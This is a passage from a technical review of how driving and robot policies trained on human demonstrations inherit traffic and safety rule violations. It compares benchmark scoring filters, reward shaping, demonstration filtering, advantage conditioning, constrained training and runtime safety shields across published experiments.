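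Burnwal and colleagues derive this loss from a problem with an explicit limit, but the limit appears in neither the loss nor the rule for $\lambda$. An engineer can make the policy more cautious by raising the base value but cannot set a maximum of, say, five violations. The researchers chose base values of 0.01 for the speed tasks and 0.005 for the others, and found that the results were sensitive to this choice.

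Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL's violation cost was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best alternative, and its return stayed high. It complied about as well as a constrained decision transformer trained with the true rewards and violation costs. SafeDICE did about as well as ordinary cloning on most tasks, and preference weighting did better than both but worse than OSIL. Burnwal and colleagues did not include SafeMIL in the comparison.

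They suggest that SafeDICE did poorly because the mixed set contained many trajectories with intermediate violation costs. But in the SafeMIL experiments, the unlabeled trajectories came only from the best and worst quarters by violation cost, as SafeDICE assumes. SafeDICE still did worse than ordinary cloning on the swimmer task, so there must be some other weakness, perhaps in the classifier or the choice of settings. Both sets of results come from the team behind the competing methods, though the team used the original SafeDICE code.

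Burnwal and colleagues also replaced the learned violation cost with the true one, which made almost no difference on the speed tasks. On the circling task the true cost gave better results, while on the goal and button tasks the learned cost led to few violations but a lower return. For these tasks, the network had only partly recovered the true violation cost.

OSIL was trained on the circling task with 5, 10, 20 and 50 marked trajectories. Its performance declined gradually as the number fell, but it outperformed the alternatives at every size. The paper's explanation is that a handful of trajectories may not include every kind of violation. When 20% of the 50 marked trajectories were random picks from the mixed set, OSIL still outperformed the alternatives, though it got worse as that share rose to 50%.

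The choice of marked examples also matters. In the main experiments, every marked trajectory combined many violations with a high return, like a driver who saves time by running red lights. When Burnwal and colleagues instead marked trajectories with many violations and low returns, and added low-return trajectories to the mixed set, neither OSIL nor any of the alternatives learned a safe policy on the two tasks they tried. They explain that a trajectory can have a low return for many reasons, such as the agent standing still or going the wrong way, and a few examples cannot cover them all.

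## Driving experiments on human logs

Unlike the simulated tasks, recordings of real traffic do not include a count of violations, so researchers infer the violations from a map, the tracked positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights. All of these contain errors, and most driving benchmarks check only a few rules. As a result, researchers often test a remedy for a violation without knowing how often the drivers in the data committed it.

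### What benchmarks reveal about the human drivers

Several of the experiments below use nuPlan, a large public collection of recorded drives, or NAVSIM, a benchmark built on it. In NAVSIM, a policy receives the camera images from a recorded moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator then drives a car along that path. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the score for each scene in the first version of NAVSIM:

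$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. TTC is 1 if no collision is imminent, EP measures progress along the route, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

The human drivers scored close to perfect on this measure. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi on a policy trained without human demonstrations, gives them an average of 100 out of 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Almost all the points they lost were for progress, where they averaged 87.5. The formula has no term for speed limits, traffic lights or stop signs. It also misses most tailgating, because a car that follows five meters behind another at the same speed is not on course to hit it.

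nuPlan has its own score, which comes from letting the policy control the car for 15 seconds and also covers speeding and driving direction. When the simulator replayed the other traffic as recorded, the human drivers' paths scored 93.5 and 94.0 on two general sets of scenes and 86.0 on a set of hard ones. The drivers clearly lost some points, but *DriveZero* breaks the score down by rule only for its own policy. The drivers may have been speeding or braking hard, or the map may have been wrong.

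These gaps also affect what it means for a policy to outscore people. Xiaomi's best camera-based planner scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. It did slightly worse than the humans on collisions (99.2) and drivable area (99.4), but scored higher overall because it covered more ground in four seconds, with a progress score of 92.5, and NAVSIM doesn't check the speed limit.

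### The human-reference filter

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the second version of NAVSIM, which adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The score for a scene is

$$\prod_{m\in P} f_m\;\cdot\;\frac{\sum_{m\in A} w_m f_m}{\sum_{m\in A} w_m}$$

The set $P$ contains the terms for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights, so a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. The set $A$ contains time to collision and progress, each weighted 5, and lane keeping and two comfort terms, each weighted 2.

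Normally $f_m$ is the policy's own score on term $m$. But if the human driver in the same scene scored 0 on that term, the human-reference filter sets $f_m$ to 1, whatever the policy did. A policy that runs a red light usually scores zero for the scene, but if the human driver ran the light too, the policy can still get full marks.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. The first is annotation errors. If the map puts the edge of the road half a meter too far in, a driver who stays on the real road will seem to leave it, and without the filter a policy would have to swerve to score well. The second is that some maneuvers are justified even though they break a rule, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. *CLOVER* (2026) likewise describes the filter as a way to reduce false-positive penalties.

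However, the filter does not distinguish bad habits from annotation errors or necessary maneuvers. Suppose 10,000 scenes each contain a red light. The human drivers run 500 of the lights, and a cloned policy runs 400 of those and 100 others. The policy breaks the rule in 5% of scenes, but the filter ignores the 400 violations that the drivers also committed, which leaves 1%. If cleaning the training data then eliminates those 400 violations, the policy's average traffic-light score stays at 99. Its total score could even fall, because a policy that stops makes less progress.

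The more common a violation is among human drivers, the larger the share of the clone's violations the filter hides. If NAVSIM scored stop signs and 30% of drivers rolled through them at random, a clone that samples from its probabilities would roll through in 30% of scenes. The filter would remove 9 percentage points of this, leaving a violation rate of 21%. If 99.5% of drivers rolled through, the clone would do so in almost every scene, but the filter would leave a violation rate of only about 0.5%.

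The severity of the policy's violation doesn't matter either. If the human driver scored 0 for driving direction after a short detour into the opposite lane, a policy that stayed there for the full four seconds would get full marks on that term. A score of one half is also possible for driving direction, and the filter does not apply if the human got that score.

Published traffic-light scores are close to the maximum. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores between 99.6 and 99.9 for ten planners on the standard NAVSIM test set. These averages include scenes without a traffic light. If only one scene in ten had a red light, a score of 99.6 would mean that the policy ran 4% of the red lights, in addition to any violations that the filter removed from the score.

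Cao and colleagues tested whether their score predicts how planners behave in closed loop, when they control the car continuously. In the score's second stage, after the first four seconds, the planner plans again from artificially rendered views near where its path ended, which tests how well it recovers from drift. Across 83 planners, the combined score explained 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 70% for a single stage. But the test left out the traffic-light and lane-keeping terms because nuPlan doesn't support them in closed loop, so the result provides no evidence about how well the traffic-light term predicts behavior at real lights.

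Software errors have affected the filter as well. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before a correction to the filter's code separately from later ones, so readers should check which version a paper used before comparing results. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a numerical fault that occurs with some versions of NAVSIM's supporting software. NAVSIM runs the human driver's path through the same simulation code as the policy's, and the fault made these simulations go wrong. The simulated human then failed rules, and the filter gave policies credit for rules they had not followed. On 450 test cases, replacing only the faulty solver moved policies that could not see other road users back to last place. The paper recommends reporting how often the filter overwrites a score, which would also show how many inherited violations it might be hiding.

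### Red-light violations without imitation

Xiaomi's experiment with traffic lights concerns violations that a policy did not copy from people. The policy learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and adjusting them to increase a reward. It started with random settings and used only the scenes and destinations from the nuPlan recordings. The reward penalized collisions and leaving the road, gave a bonus for reaching the destination, and added small amounts for behavior such as staying in lane and not speeding, but it had no term for traffic lights.

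For the experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the policy that could both see the state of the lights. One had the usual reward, and the other also had a training objective against running red lights. They counted a violation only if the human driver in the same scene had complied. With the new objective, the violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but the nuPlan score fell on every test:

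| Test scenes | Other traffic | Usual reward | With red-light objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Val14) | Replayed | 94.29 | 93.08 |
| General (Val14) | Reacts to the car | 93.19 | 91.35 |
| Hard (Test14-hard) | Replayed | 84.85 | 81.71 |
| Hard (Test14-hard) | Reacts to the car | 85.65 | 82.96 |
| Random (Test14-random) | Replayed | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Random (Test14-random) | Reacts to the car | 93.09 | 91.79 |

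The policy did not inherit these violations from human drivers. The count excludes scenes where the human driver ran the light, and the policy was trained without imitation, so it couldn't have copied this from human drivers in other scenes. The reward is a more likely cause. Training discounted later rewards by 1% per step, at five steps a second, so waiting ten seconds at a light reduced the value of the destination bonus by about 40%. Each training episode lasted only 22 seconds, so the policy could miss the bonus altogether if it waited at a long red light.

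Human violations could still influence such a policy indirectly. During training, its destinations were places the human driver later reached. If the driver ran a red light, the destination might lie beyond it, and the policy would earn the bonus for running it too.

It is unclear how much of the lower score is a real performance loss. nuPlan's score has no term for traffic lights, so a policy that waits at a red light can lose progress points and gains none for obeying the law. The researchers draw the same conclusion and recommend reporting the violation rate next to the score, but they don't say which parts of the score fell or report repeated training runs. The policy may also have become worse in ways unrelated to waiting, particularly on the hard scenes, where its score fell most.

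Xiaomi left the red-light objective out of the policy behind its main results. The camera-based planner learned to imitate that policy's paths instead of human ones. On the rendered views in a hard NAVSIM test, the planner trained without extra simulated scenes scored 98.6 for traffic lights, while planners that learned from human paths scored between 97.6 and 99.2. Replacing the human demonstrators thus made no obvious difference to red-light compliance, at least after the filter.

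### Giving more weight to braking

Besides the extra training on recognizing lights and stop lines described earlier, Sudhakar and colleagues tested a form of reweighting on their model, which imitates human drivers. Hard braking makes up about 1.5% of frames in their recordings and setting off from a standstill about 2.8%, so both have little influence on the average loss. They gave examples with strong braking or acceleration up to 15 times the weight of ordinary driving, then rescaled all the weights to average 1. Combining this with the recognition training left red-light crossings at 6.8%. False stops at green lights fell from 4.0% to 3.9%, and the average error in speed at the stop line fell from 0.77 to 0.71 m/s. They did not measure compliance for reweighting alone.

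The method's weights depend on how the car moves, not on whether it obeys the rule, and the method was not designed to reduce inherited violations. A driver who slows from 50 km/h to 10 km/h and rolls through a stop sign gets extra weight for braking, just like a driver who stops, while a driver who runs a red light at constant speed gets none. The method might therefore reduce the influence of drivers who ignore a light completely, but it would do little about rolled stops unless the weight depended on whether the car came to a complete stop before the line. The recordings already contain most of the information this requires, because the car's perception system estimates where stop lines are.

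### Adding a reward to imitation

Another approach is to keep imitating people but also reward the policy for following the rules. An early large-scale example is a study by Waymo and its research partners. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(x_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid x)\big]$$

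The second term is ordinary behavior cloning. In the first term, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and the reward $R$ is negative when the car is within a meter of another vehicle or the road edge and zero otherwise. Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of imitation, whereas in the Lagrangian method it set the strength of the penalty.

The experiments measured how often a policy collided or left the road in ten-second scenes, and how far it got compared with the human driver. All the policies in the table were trained on the hardest tenth of a set of recordings. "Imitation in simulation" refers to MGAIL, a method that learns to imitate people while controlling a simulated car.

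| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it did no better than that method and made less progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large increase in failures.

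The reward is the same for stopping at an empty crossing and driving through on red, so the policy's choice depends on the imitation term, which favors whatever people did. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy follows traffic rules only because it imitates drivers who do. They also sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of imitation in simulation by type. The combined method had 8 collisions from clipping an object, compared with 16 for imitation, but 7 from moving into another lane, compared with none. It had 1 collision after running a red light, and imitation had 2. The sample is small and leaves out red-light violations that didn't end in a crash, so it can't show how often either policy ran a light.

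### Rewarding compliance with the Highway Code

More recent work puts traffic rules into the reward. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into checks that a program can run. The speed check sets a maximum speed for each of the road layout, the weather, the visibility and the nearby road users, and applies the lowest. The distance check multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as one for a wet road. The priority check requires the car to start slowing when it has to give way, for example to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

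The model takes an image and a text description and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned by imitation, and the researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for each applicable rule the model satisfied and −1 for each it broke, minus the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's. The researchers tried three versions of the learning algorithm and tested each on about 3,600 new images.

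| Rule | Compliance after imitation | Compliance after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Speed in poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | About 2–4 points higher |
| Priority for other road users | 0% | About 86–100%, depending on the algorithm |

Following distance improved least. Dagda and colleagues explain that it depends on how the vehicle ahead behaves and requires constant adjustment, while giving way only requires the car to start braking.

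The demonstrator in this study was a program, not a person. It drove around the CARLA simulator, following a planned route and reacting to red lights and obstacles ahead. Dagda and colleagues say the poor result on icy roads shows that demonstrations do not always comply with traffic rules. This is plausible, since nothing in their description of the program suggests that it slowed down for ice. However, they don't report how often the program itself complied, so it is unclear how many of the violations were inherited.

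The results could also be explained by the first model being a poor copy of its demonstrator. After imitation, its average throttle error was 47%. The best version of reinforcement learning reduced this to 19%, and the steering error from 19% to 5%. If the demonstrator had ignored pedestrians and the final model had learned to brake for them, we would expect the model's driving to become less like the demonstrator's in those scenes. Overall, it became much more similar. Imitation lasted four passes through the data, and reinforcement learning lasted another 15 while still penalizing differences from the demonstrator. The study doesn't include a run with this penalty but no traffic rules, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from longer training.

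The paper does include runs that leave one rule out of the reward at a time. Without the priority rule, priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1%. They also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, even though the priority rule was still in the reward. Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behavior it describes. But for priority, the other two rules seem to have mattered almost as much, perhaps because all three encourage braking.

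Some of the roads labeled icy may only have been wet. The researchers recorded the training data in clear and rainy weather, and a separate vision-language model labeled roads as icy based on the images. The same model supplied the scene descriptions for both the reward and the test, so a policy that learned to slow down wherever the model labeled the road icy would score 100% even if the labels were wrong.

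The study found no performance loss, but it measured performance as similarity to the demonstrator. When driving straight, the best-performing version braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two versions. This could make journeys slower or less comfortable. The researchers did not measure either effect, because the model never controlled a car for a whole journey, even in simulation.

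### Adding alternatives to the human path

A policy can also learn from better paths for the same scene. Rao and colleagues created these by smoothly stretching, shortening or shifting each recorded path. They simulated a car following each variation and kept up to 32 per scene that got full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and driving direction, and scored at least 95 overall. This produced 2.61 million alternatives for 95,998 scenes. In 55% of those scenes, at least one alternative scored higher than the human driver.

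The planner did better when it learned from the alternatives as well as the human paths. In one comparison, its average NAVSIM score rose from 93.78 to 94.42. The main drawback was the amount of computation. With at least 3,072 variations for each of more than 100,000 scenes, the researchers had to simulate over 300 million paths.

However, the method offers little protection against inherited violations. The human path remains a training target in every scene, and matching it has four times the weight of matching the alternatives. In 7,265 scenes, or 7%, no alternative passed and the planner learned from the human path alone. Each of these scenes still had at least 256 variations that scored 95 or more, because the researchers had excluded scenes with fewer. A path with that score must have full marks for everything except progress, so these variations can only have failed the additional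 checks, which cover driving direction, the route and whether a car could follow the path smoothly. If the human driver was on the wrong side of the road, most variations of that path would be there too, and the planner would learn from the original violation.

The selection also doesn't check for traffic lights or stop signs, and its only speed limit is 25 m/s (90 km/h) on every road. This could introduce violations that nobody demonstrated. If a driver stops at a red light, a variation that ends eight meters further on might cross the line, pass every check and become a training example. Where human drivers scored below 95, they nearly always lost points for progress alone, so the higher-scoring alternatives tend to go further. On traffic lights, the planner scored 99.7 after training on real scenes and 99.6 with simulated scenes added, which was the lowest of the ten planners compared.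 The differences are only a few tenths of a point and could have other causes, but their direction is consistent with some alternatives crossing red lights.

Adding a traffic-light check would fix only part of this. If a driver runs a light at 50 km/h, a car that instead brakes at 3 m/s² would travel 24 meters less in the same four seconds. The search shortens paths by at most 15 meters, so it would not find this alternative. The method would also have to search more widely around the paths of drivers who broke the rule.

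### How much data a filter can discard

None of these experiments compared a model trained on all the human drives with one trained on only the compliant ones, so they don't measure what filtering would achieve. But Lu and colleagues did test how training on fewer recordings affects a policy. When they trained a behavior cloning policy on 6.4 million ten-second segments, it failed in 4.35% of all test scenes. With the same method, the failure rate was 3.64% after training on 400,000 difficult segments (one-sixteenth of the data) and 6.85% after training on 40,000 very difficult ones (1/160 of the data).

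Filtering demonstrations for compliance would probably do more harm than these figures suggest. Lu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a collision was most likely, so their smaller datasets contained many of the situations that matter for their test. Removing rolled stops would instead thin out the data from quiet crossings, where drivers roll most often, and their test would not detect the resulting violations.

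## Robot experiments with human operators

Human operators usually demonstrate a task by steering a robot's arm remotely. While doing so, they may break rules by pressing too hard, moving the arm through a space reserved for people, knocking over nearby objects or skipping a required step. Some of these rules are written down, such as the two kinds of limit in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. The first kind allows contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below the threshold for pain or injury. The second allows none, so the robot must stand still whenever it could touch someone.

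An operator who grips a spoon by its slippery edge breaks no rule, but a robot that copies the grip may drop the spoon. The studies of filtering and conditioning below measure only such poor technique and task failure, while the studies of explicit constraints count rule violations. Methods that select for success tend to remove poor technique because it makes a robot less successful, but they may keep violations, which often save time or effort.

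### Filtering demonstrations by their effect on the robot

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks, using data of varying quality. Its benchmark, robomimic, is still in use. According to *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), six operators of different proficiency provided 300 demonstrations per task for some of the robomimic datasets.

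Keeping only the most skilled demonstrations can lower a robot's success rate. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) discarded the demonstrations with the lowest quality labels first on three robomimic tasks, and the success rate fell on two of them. Removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at placing a nut on a peg, while about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. Newer filters therefore judge each demonstration by how it affects the trained policy.

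In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) describe Demo-SCORE, a method for choosing which demonstrations to train a robot on. Every demonstration in their data completes the task, but a robot can copy some more reliably than others. They train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task at several points during training. They then train a small network to distinguish situations in successful attempts from those in failed ones. To avoid a network that works for only one version of the policy, they test it on attempts from a later version. They keep the demonstrations that the network scores above the average for the robot's own attempts.

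Chen and colleagues tested the method on ALOHA, a real two-armed robot, with 40 to 120 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points, and by almost 30 on average. On a harder task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the rate of complete success rose from 0% to 20%. The filter tended to discard demonstrations in which the operator grasped a marker by the edge of its cap or approached a strawberry from above.

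In a simulated version of the nut-and-peg task, the researchers mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with those of simple programs. The filter removed between 16% and 67% of the data, depending on the mixture. In one set, only 20 demonstrations came from a program, but the filter removed 35, so at least 15 of those were the skilled person's. The table compares the filter with other methods on this task and on a two-armed insertion task where all the demonstrators were programs.

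| Method | Type | Success, nut and peg | Success, two-armed insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning everything | No remedy | 79.9% | 58.3% |
| Less weight for demonstrations the policy fits poorly | Reweighting | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| Success or failure as an extra input | Conditioning | 87.1% | 61.3% |
| Adding the robot's successful attempts | More data | 88.2% | 79.9% |
| Demo-SCORE | Filtering | 94.4% | 90.8% |

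Filtering and conditioning used different labels, so these results don't show that filtering is inherently better. Every demonstration had succeeded, so the conditioned policy was trained with the same label on reliable and unreliable ones. Demo-SCORE used the small network's scores to tell them apart. A fairer test would condition the policy on those scores. The weights had a similar weakness, since they depended on how well the policy fit a demonstration, not on how well the demonstrated technique worked.

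Removing short pieces of demonstrations worked about as well as removing whole ones, with 93.4% success on the nut-and-peg task. This is useful for long tasks, where removing a whole demonstration because of one bad grasp would discard several minutes of good data.

CUPID, the method by Agia and colleagues, estimates how the robot's success rate would change if a demonstration $d$ counted for more in training:

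$$\text{influence}(d)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(x',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(x,a)\in d} I\big((x',a'),(x,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one of the robot's attempts, with $H$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $I$ estimates how much more likely the policy would become to take action $a'$ in situation $x'$ if the demonstrated step $(x,a)$ had more weight. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. The estimate comes from the network's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn.

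Agia and colleagues tested three tasks on a real Franka arm, with 25 trials per policy:

- **Tying a rope in a figure eight.** The 160 demonstrations ranged from smooth to hesitant, and CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and selecting new ones.
- **Tucking a bin under a shelf.** In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator lifted it into position first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed, while policies trained on CUPID's selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.
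- **Pulling a book from a shelf.** The right direction depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations it also went along with the background color. Removing half the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

In the bin task, a competing filter that favors predictable demonstrations kept too many of the sliding ones because sliding looks smoother. A filter like this could also favor rule violations, since skipping a step may make a demonstration shorter and smoother.

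The researchers also fine-tuned π0, a large robot model with broad pretraining, on the rope and bin data. The model could not complete the tasks reliably when trained on all of it, but did much better when trained on only the filtered data. Its pretraining on many tasks had not made it robust to bad demonstrations.

Both filters can remove a habit that makes the robot fail, but a habit that breaks a rule may help it succeed. Suppose that half the operators skip one step of a ten-step cleaning procedure and nobody checks for that step. If the robot completes each step 95% of the time, it finishes all ten steps in 60% of attempts and the shortened procedure in 63%. A filter based on success would slightly favor the demonstrations that skip the step.

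Engineers could instead mark each attempt by whether the robot followed the rule. Demo-SCORE would then need some attempts that followed the rule and some that broke it, which it would not have if the policy broke the rule every time. CUPID can work from failures alone, as it did in the bin task, but some of the demonstrations must still follow the rule.

### Conditioning on estimated progress

π*0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Amin and colleagues get the labels for conditioning from a second network that estimates progress.

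This value network learns from whole attempts that people have marked as successes or failures. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large additional penalty. For an attempt that is going well, the value $V$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of the actions over the next $N$ steps is

$$A=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(x_{t+N})-V(x_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If the robot had dropped the object, the second prediction would be much higher and the advantage would be negative.

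The researchers compare the advantage with a threshold for the task and add the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. They leave the text out of some training examples so that the policy can also act without it. When the robot is working, the input includes "Advantage: positive".

The model first trains this way on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For a new task, it then trains on demonstrations of that task, all labeled positive. Next, the robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes. People judge the outcomes, and the researchers retrain both networks on all the data for the task. They can repeat this cycle. Each round used 300 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, and 600 unaided attempts plus 360 with corrections for cardboard boxes.

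The final model made espresso and folded varied laundry successfully more than twice as many times per hour as the model trained only on the task's demonstrations, and its failure rate on these tasks was roughly half as high. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry.

One experiment came close to testing a rule. A T-shirt counted as correctly folded only if the collar faced up, and the researchers chose a starting position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that conditioning can remove a specific unwanted behavior on a real robot. But Amin and colleagues don't say how often the human operators left the collar facing down, so the policy may not have inherited the behavior from them.

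They also compared conditioning with advantage-weighted regression, a form of reweighting, on the T-shirts and shorts. Trained on the same robot data, the reweighted policy had a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly and completed far fewer items per hour. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the reweighted policy started from a model pretrained without the advantage labels.

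The labels can let the policy inherit rule violations in two ways. First, the researchers always label human corrections as positive because they assume that experts correct the robot well. If an operator reaches too close to a person while rescuing a failed grasp, the policy learns this as good behavior. Second, the value network favors speed, so if the people judging an espresso overlook that the robot never tamped the coffee, the skipped step looks like faster progress. If they notice and mark the attempt as a failure, the network can learn to label the skip as negative. The same applies to ROVE, whose labels also come from an estimated advantage.

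### Training under violation limits

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model with explicit limits on violations. They used simulated homes and counted five types:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but that was no longer in view
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
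- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The starting policy, SPOC, had learned to imitate shortest paths in simulation, so its violations did not come from human operators. Zhang and colleagues then trained it with the Lagrangian method, which increases the penalty for violations while their cost exceeds a limit. They set the limit at 20% of the violation cost of FLaRe, a version of the policy trained by reinforcement learning for task success alone. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average violation cost per attempt.

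| Policy | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation only) | 43% / 13.5 | 86% / 10.3 | 14% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe (reward for success) | 82% / 12.4 | 91% / 7.1 | 61% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with violations subtracted from the reward | 75% / 4.8 | 92% / 7.5 | 45% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 87% / 1.9 | 93% / 0.4 | 64% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's violation cost was 81% to 95% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rates were slightly higher. Reinforcement learning without a limit on violations roughly tripled SPOC's violation cost on the fetching task, which shows that training for success can encourage violations.

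The training scenes also mattered, because a policy learns little from a limit about hazards it never encounters in training. When the researchers used the same method to train in single rooms without the special hazards, the violation cost for finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and the success rate fell to 65%.

Total violation cost can be misleading, because a robot that gives up early has less time to break rules. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests ways of choosing safer actions with SafeVLA's trained models, therefore reports violation cost together with success and the length of each attempt. When Zhang and colleagues tested practically impossible tasks, SafeVLA's violation cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, partly because SafeVLA often stopped moving after a short search. Stopping is sensible when a task is impossible, but the robot would perform worse if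 it also gave up on difficult tasks that it could complete.

SafeVLA still commits violations because its limit applies to an average and is above zero. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to reduce them by estimating the situations from which the robot can still stay safe. Training maximizes task reward within this set of situations and favors getting back to safety near its edge. Across five benchmarks, violation cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher. A vision-language model assigned the safety scores for training using a written rubric, which saves labeling effort but makes the result depend on how well that model scores safety.

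Learning from violations is harder to justify on a real robot than in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids some of the danger by training the policy inside a learned video model that predicts progress and the risk of collision. Zhang and colleagues transferred their policy from simulation to a physical two-armed robot for a pick-up task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success or violation rates for the physical robot.

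### Shields on real robots

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's makes safety a soft goal and leaves the robot's behavior dependent on the network's output. Its own method adds a layer that enforces constraints while the robot is working, without retraining the policy. *VLSA* reports that the layer improved the rate of obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17%. Such a layer can thus make a robot more successful, perhaps because hitting an obstacle often ruins the task.

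Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test on real hardware, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. They trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task for a Franka arm that works within reach of a person. In the first task, the robot sorts blocks while a person takes other blocks from the same table, and any contact is forbidden. In the second, it takes a block from a person's hand, with an energy limit of 0.265 joules, or 0.014 joules if the hand could be clamped. In the third, it puts a fork in a person's mouth, with a limit of 0.001 joules. For a moving mass of 1 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 73, 17 and 4.5 centimeters per second.

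Their shield, PACS, can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off its planned path. PACS turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth trajectory, then repeatedly calculates where the arm and the person could be in the next few moments. The arm continues only if it could still brake in time to stay within the limit. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

Each policy made 30 attempts with the shield and 30 without it. The violation columns give the share of time during which the robot broke the limit.

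| Task and policy | Success without shield | Violations without shield | Success with shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 67% | 80% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 32% | 97% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 41% | 80% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 85% | 63% | 0% |
| Average | 79% | 56% | 80% | 0% |

A diffusion policy generates its actions from random noise, and SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model. Without the shield, every attempt included at least one violation, meaning that the arm moved too fast for a place where contact was possible, whether or not contact occurred. For the feeding attempts in the table, the researchers used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. They tried the task separately with a real person.

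The experiments also included a control barrier function, a common shield that steers the arm away from danger while changing its motion as little as possible. The policy succeeded at the sorting task 43% of the time with this shield and 80% of the time with PACS. Even when a shield intervenes correctly, it can make the arm drift away from the demonstrations. Here, the arm often ended up in positions that no operator had demonstrated, and the policy struggled to recover.

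Braking caused little drift partly because the policy's input on the real robot included camera images and joint angles but no speeds. The policy therefore received much the same input from an arm that had stopped halfway as from a moving arm at the same point in a demonstration. A policy that also used the arm's speed as an input might not resume so easily.

Simulations on three robomimic tasks showed a less obvious performance loss. When no contact was allowed, PACS succeeded in 69% of attempts and the barrier function in 4%. With braking switched off, PACS succeeded in 70%, but the original controller, without any of the shield's machinery, succeeded in 91%. Most of the loss came from the nut-and-peg task, where Römer and colleagues attribute it to small errors in converting the policy's commands into joint movements.

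The zero violation rate also depends on knowing where the person is, to within a known error, and how fast people can move.

Römer and colleagues conclude that cloning alone cannot teach a robot to interact safely with moving objects, but their results support a narrower claim. They don't report how often the operators broke the limits, and they didn't train a policy on demonstrations from operators who always kept to them. The policies could have inherited their violations from the operators, or they could have failed to learn how the operators reacted to a moving person.

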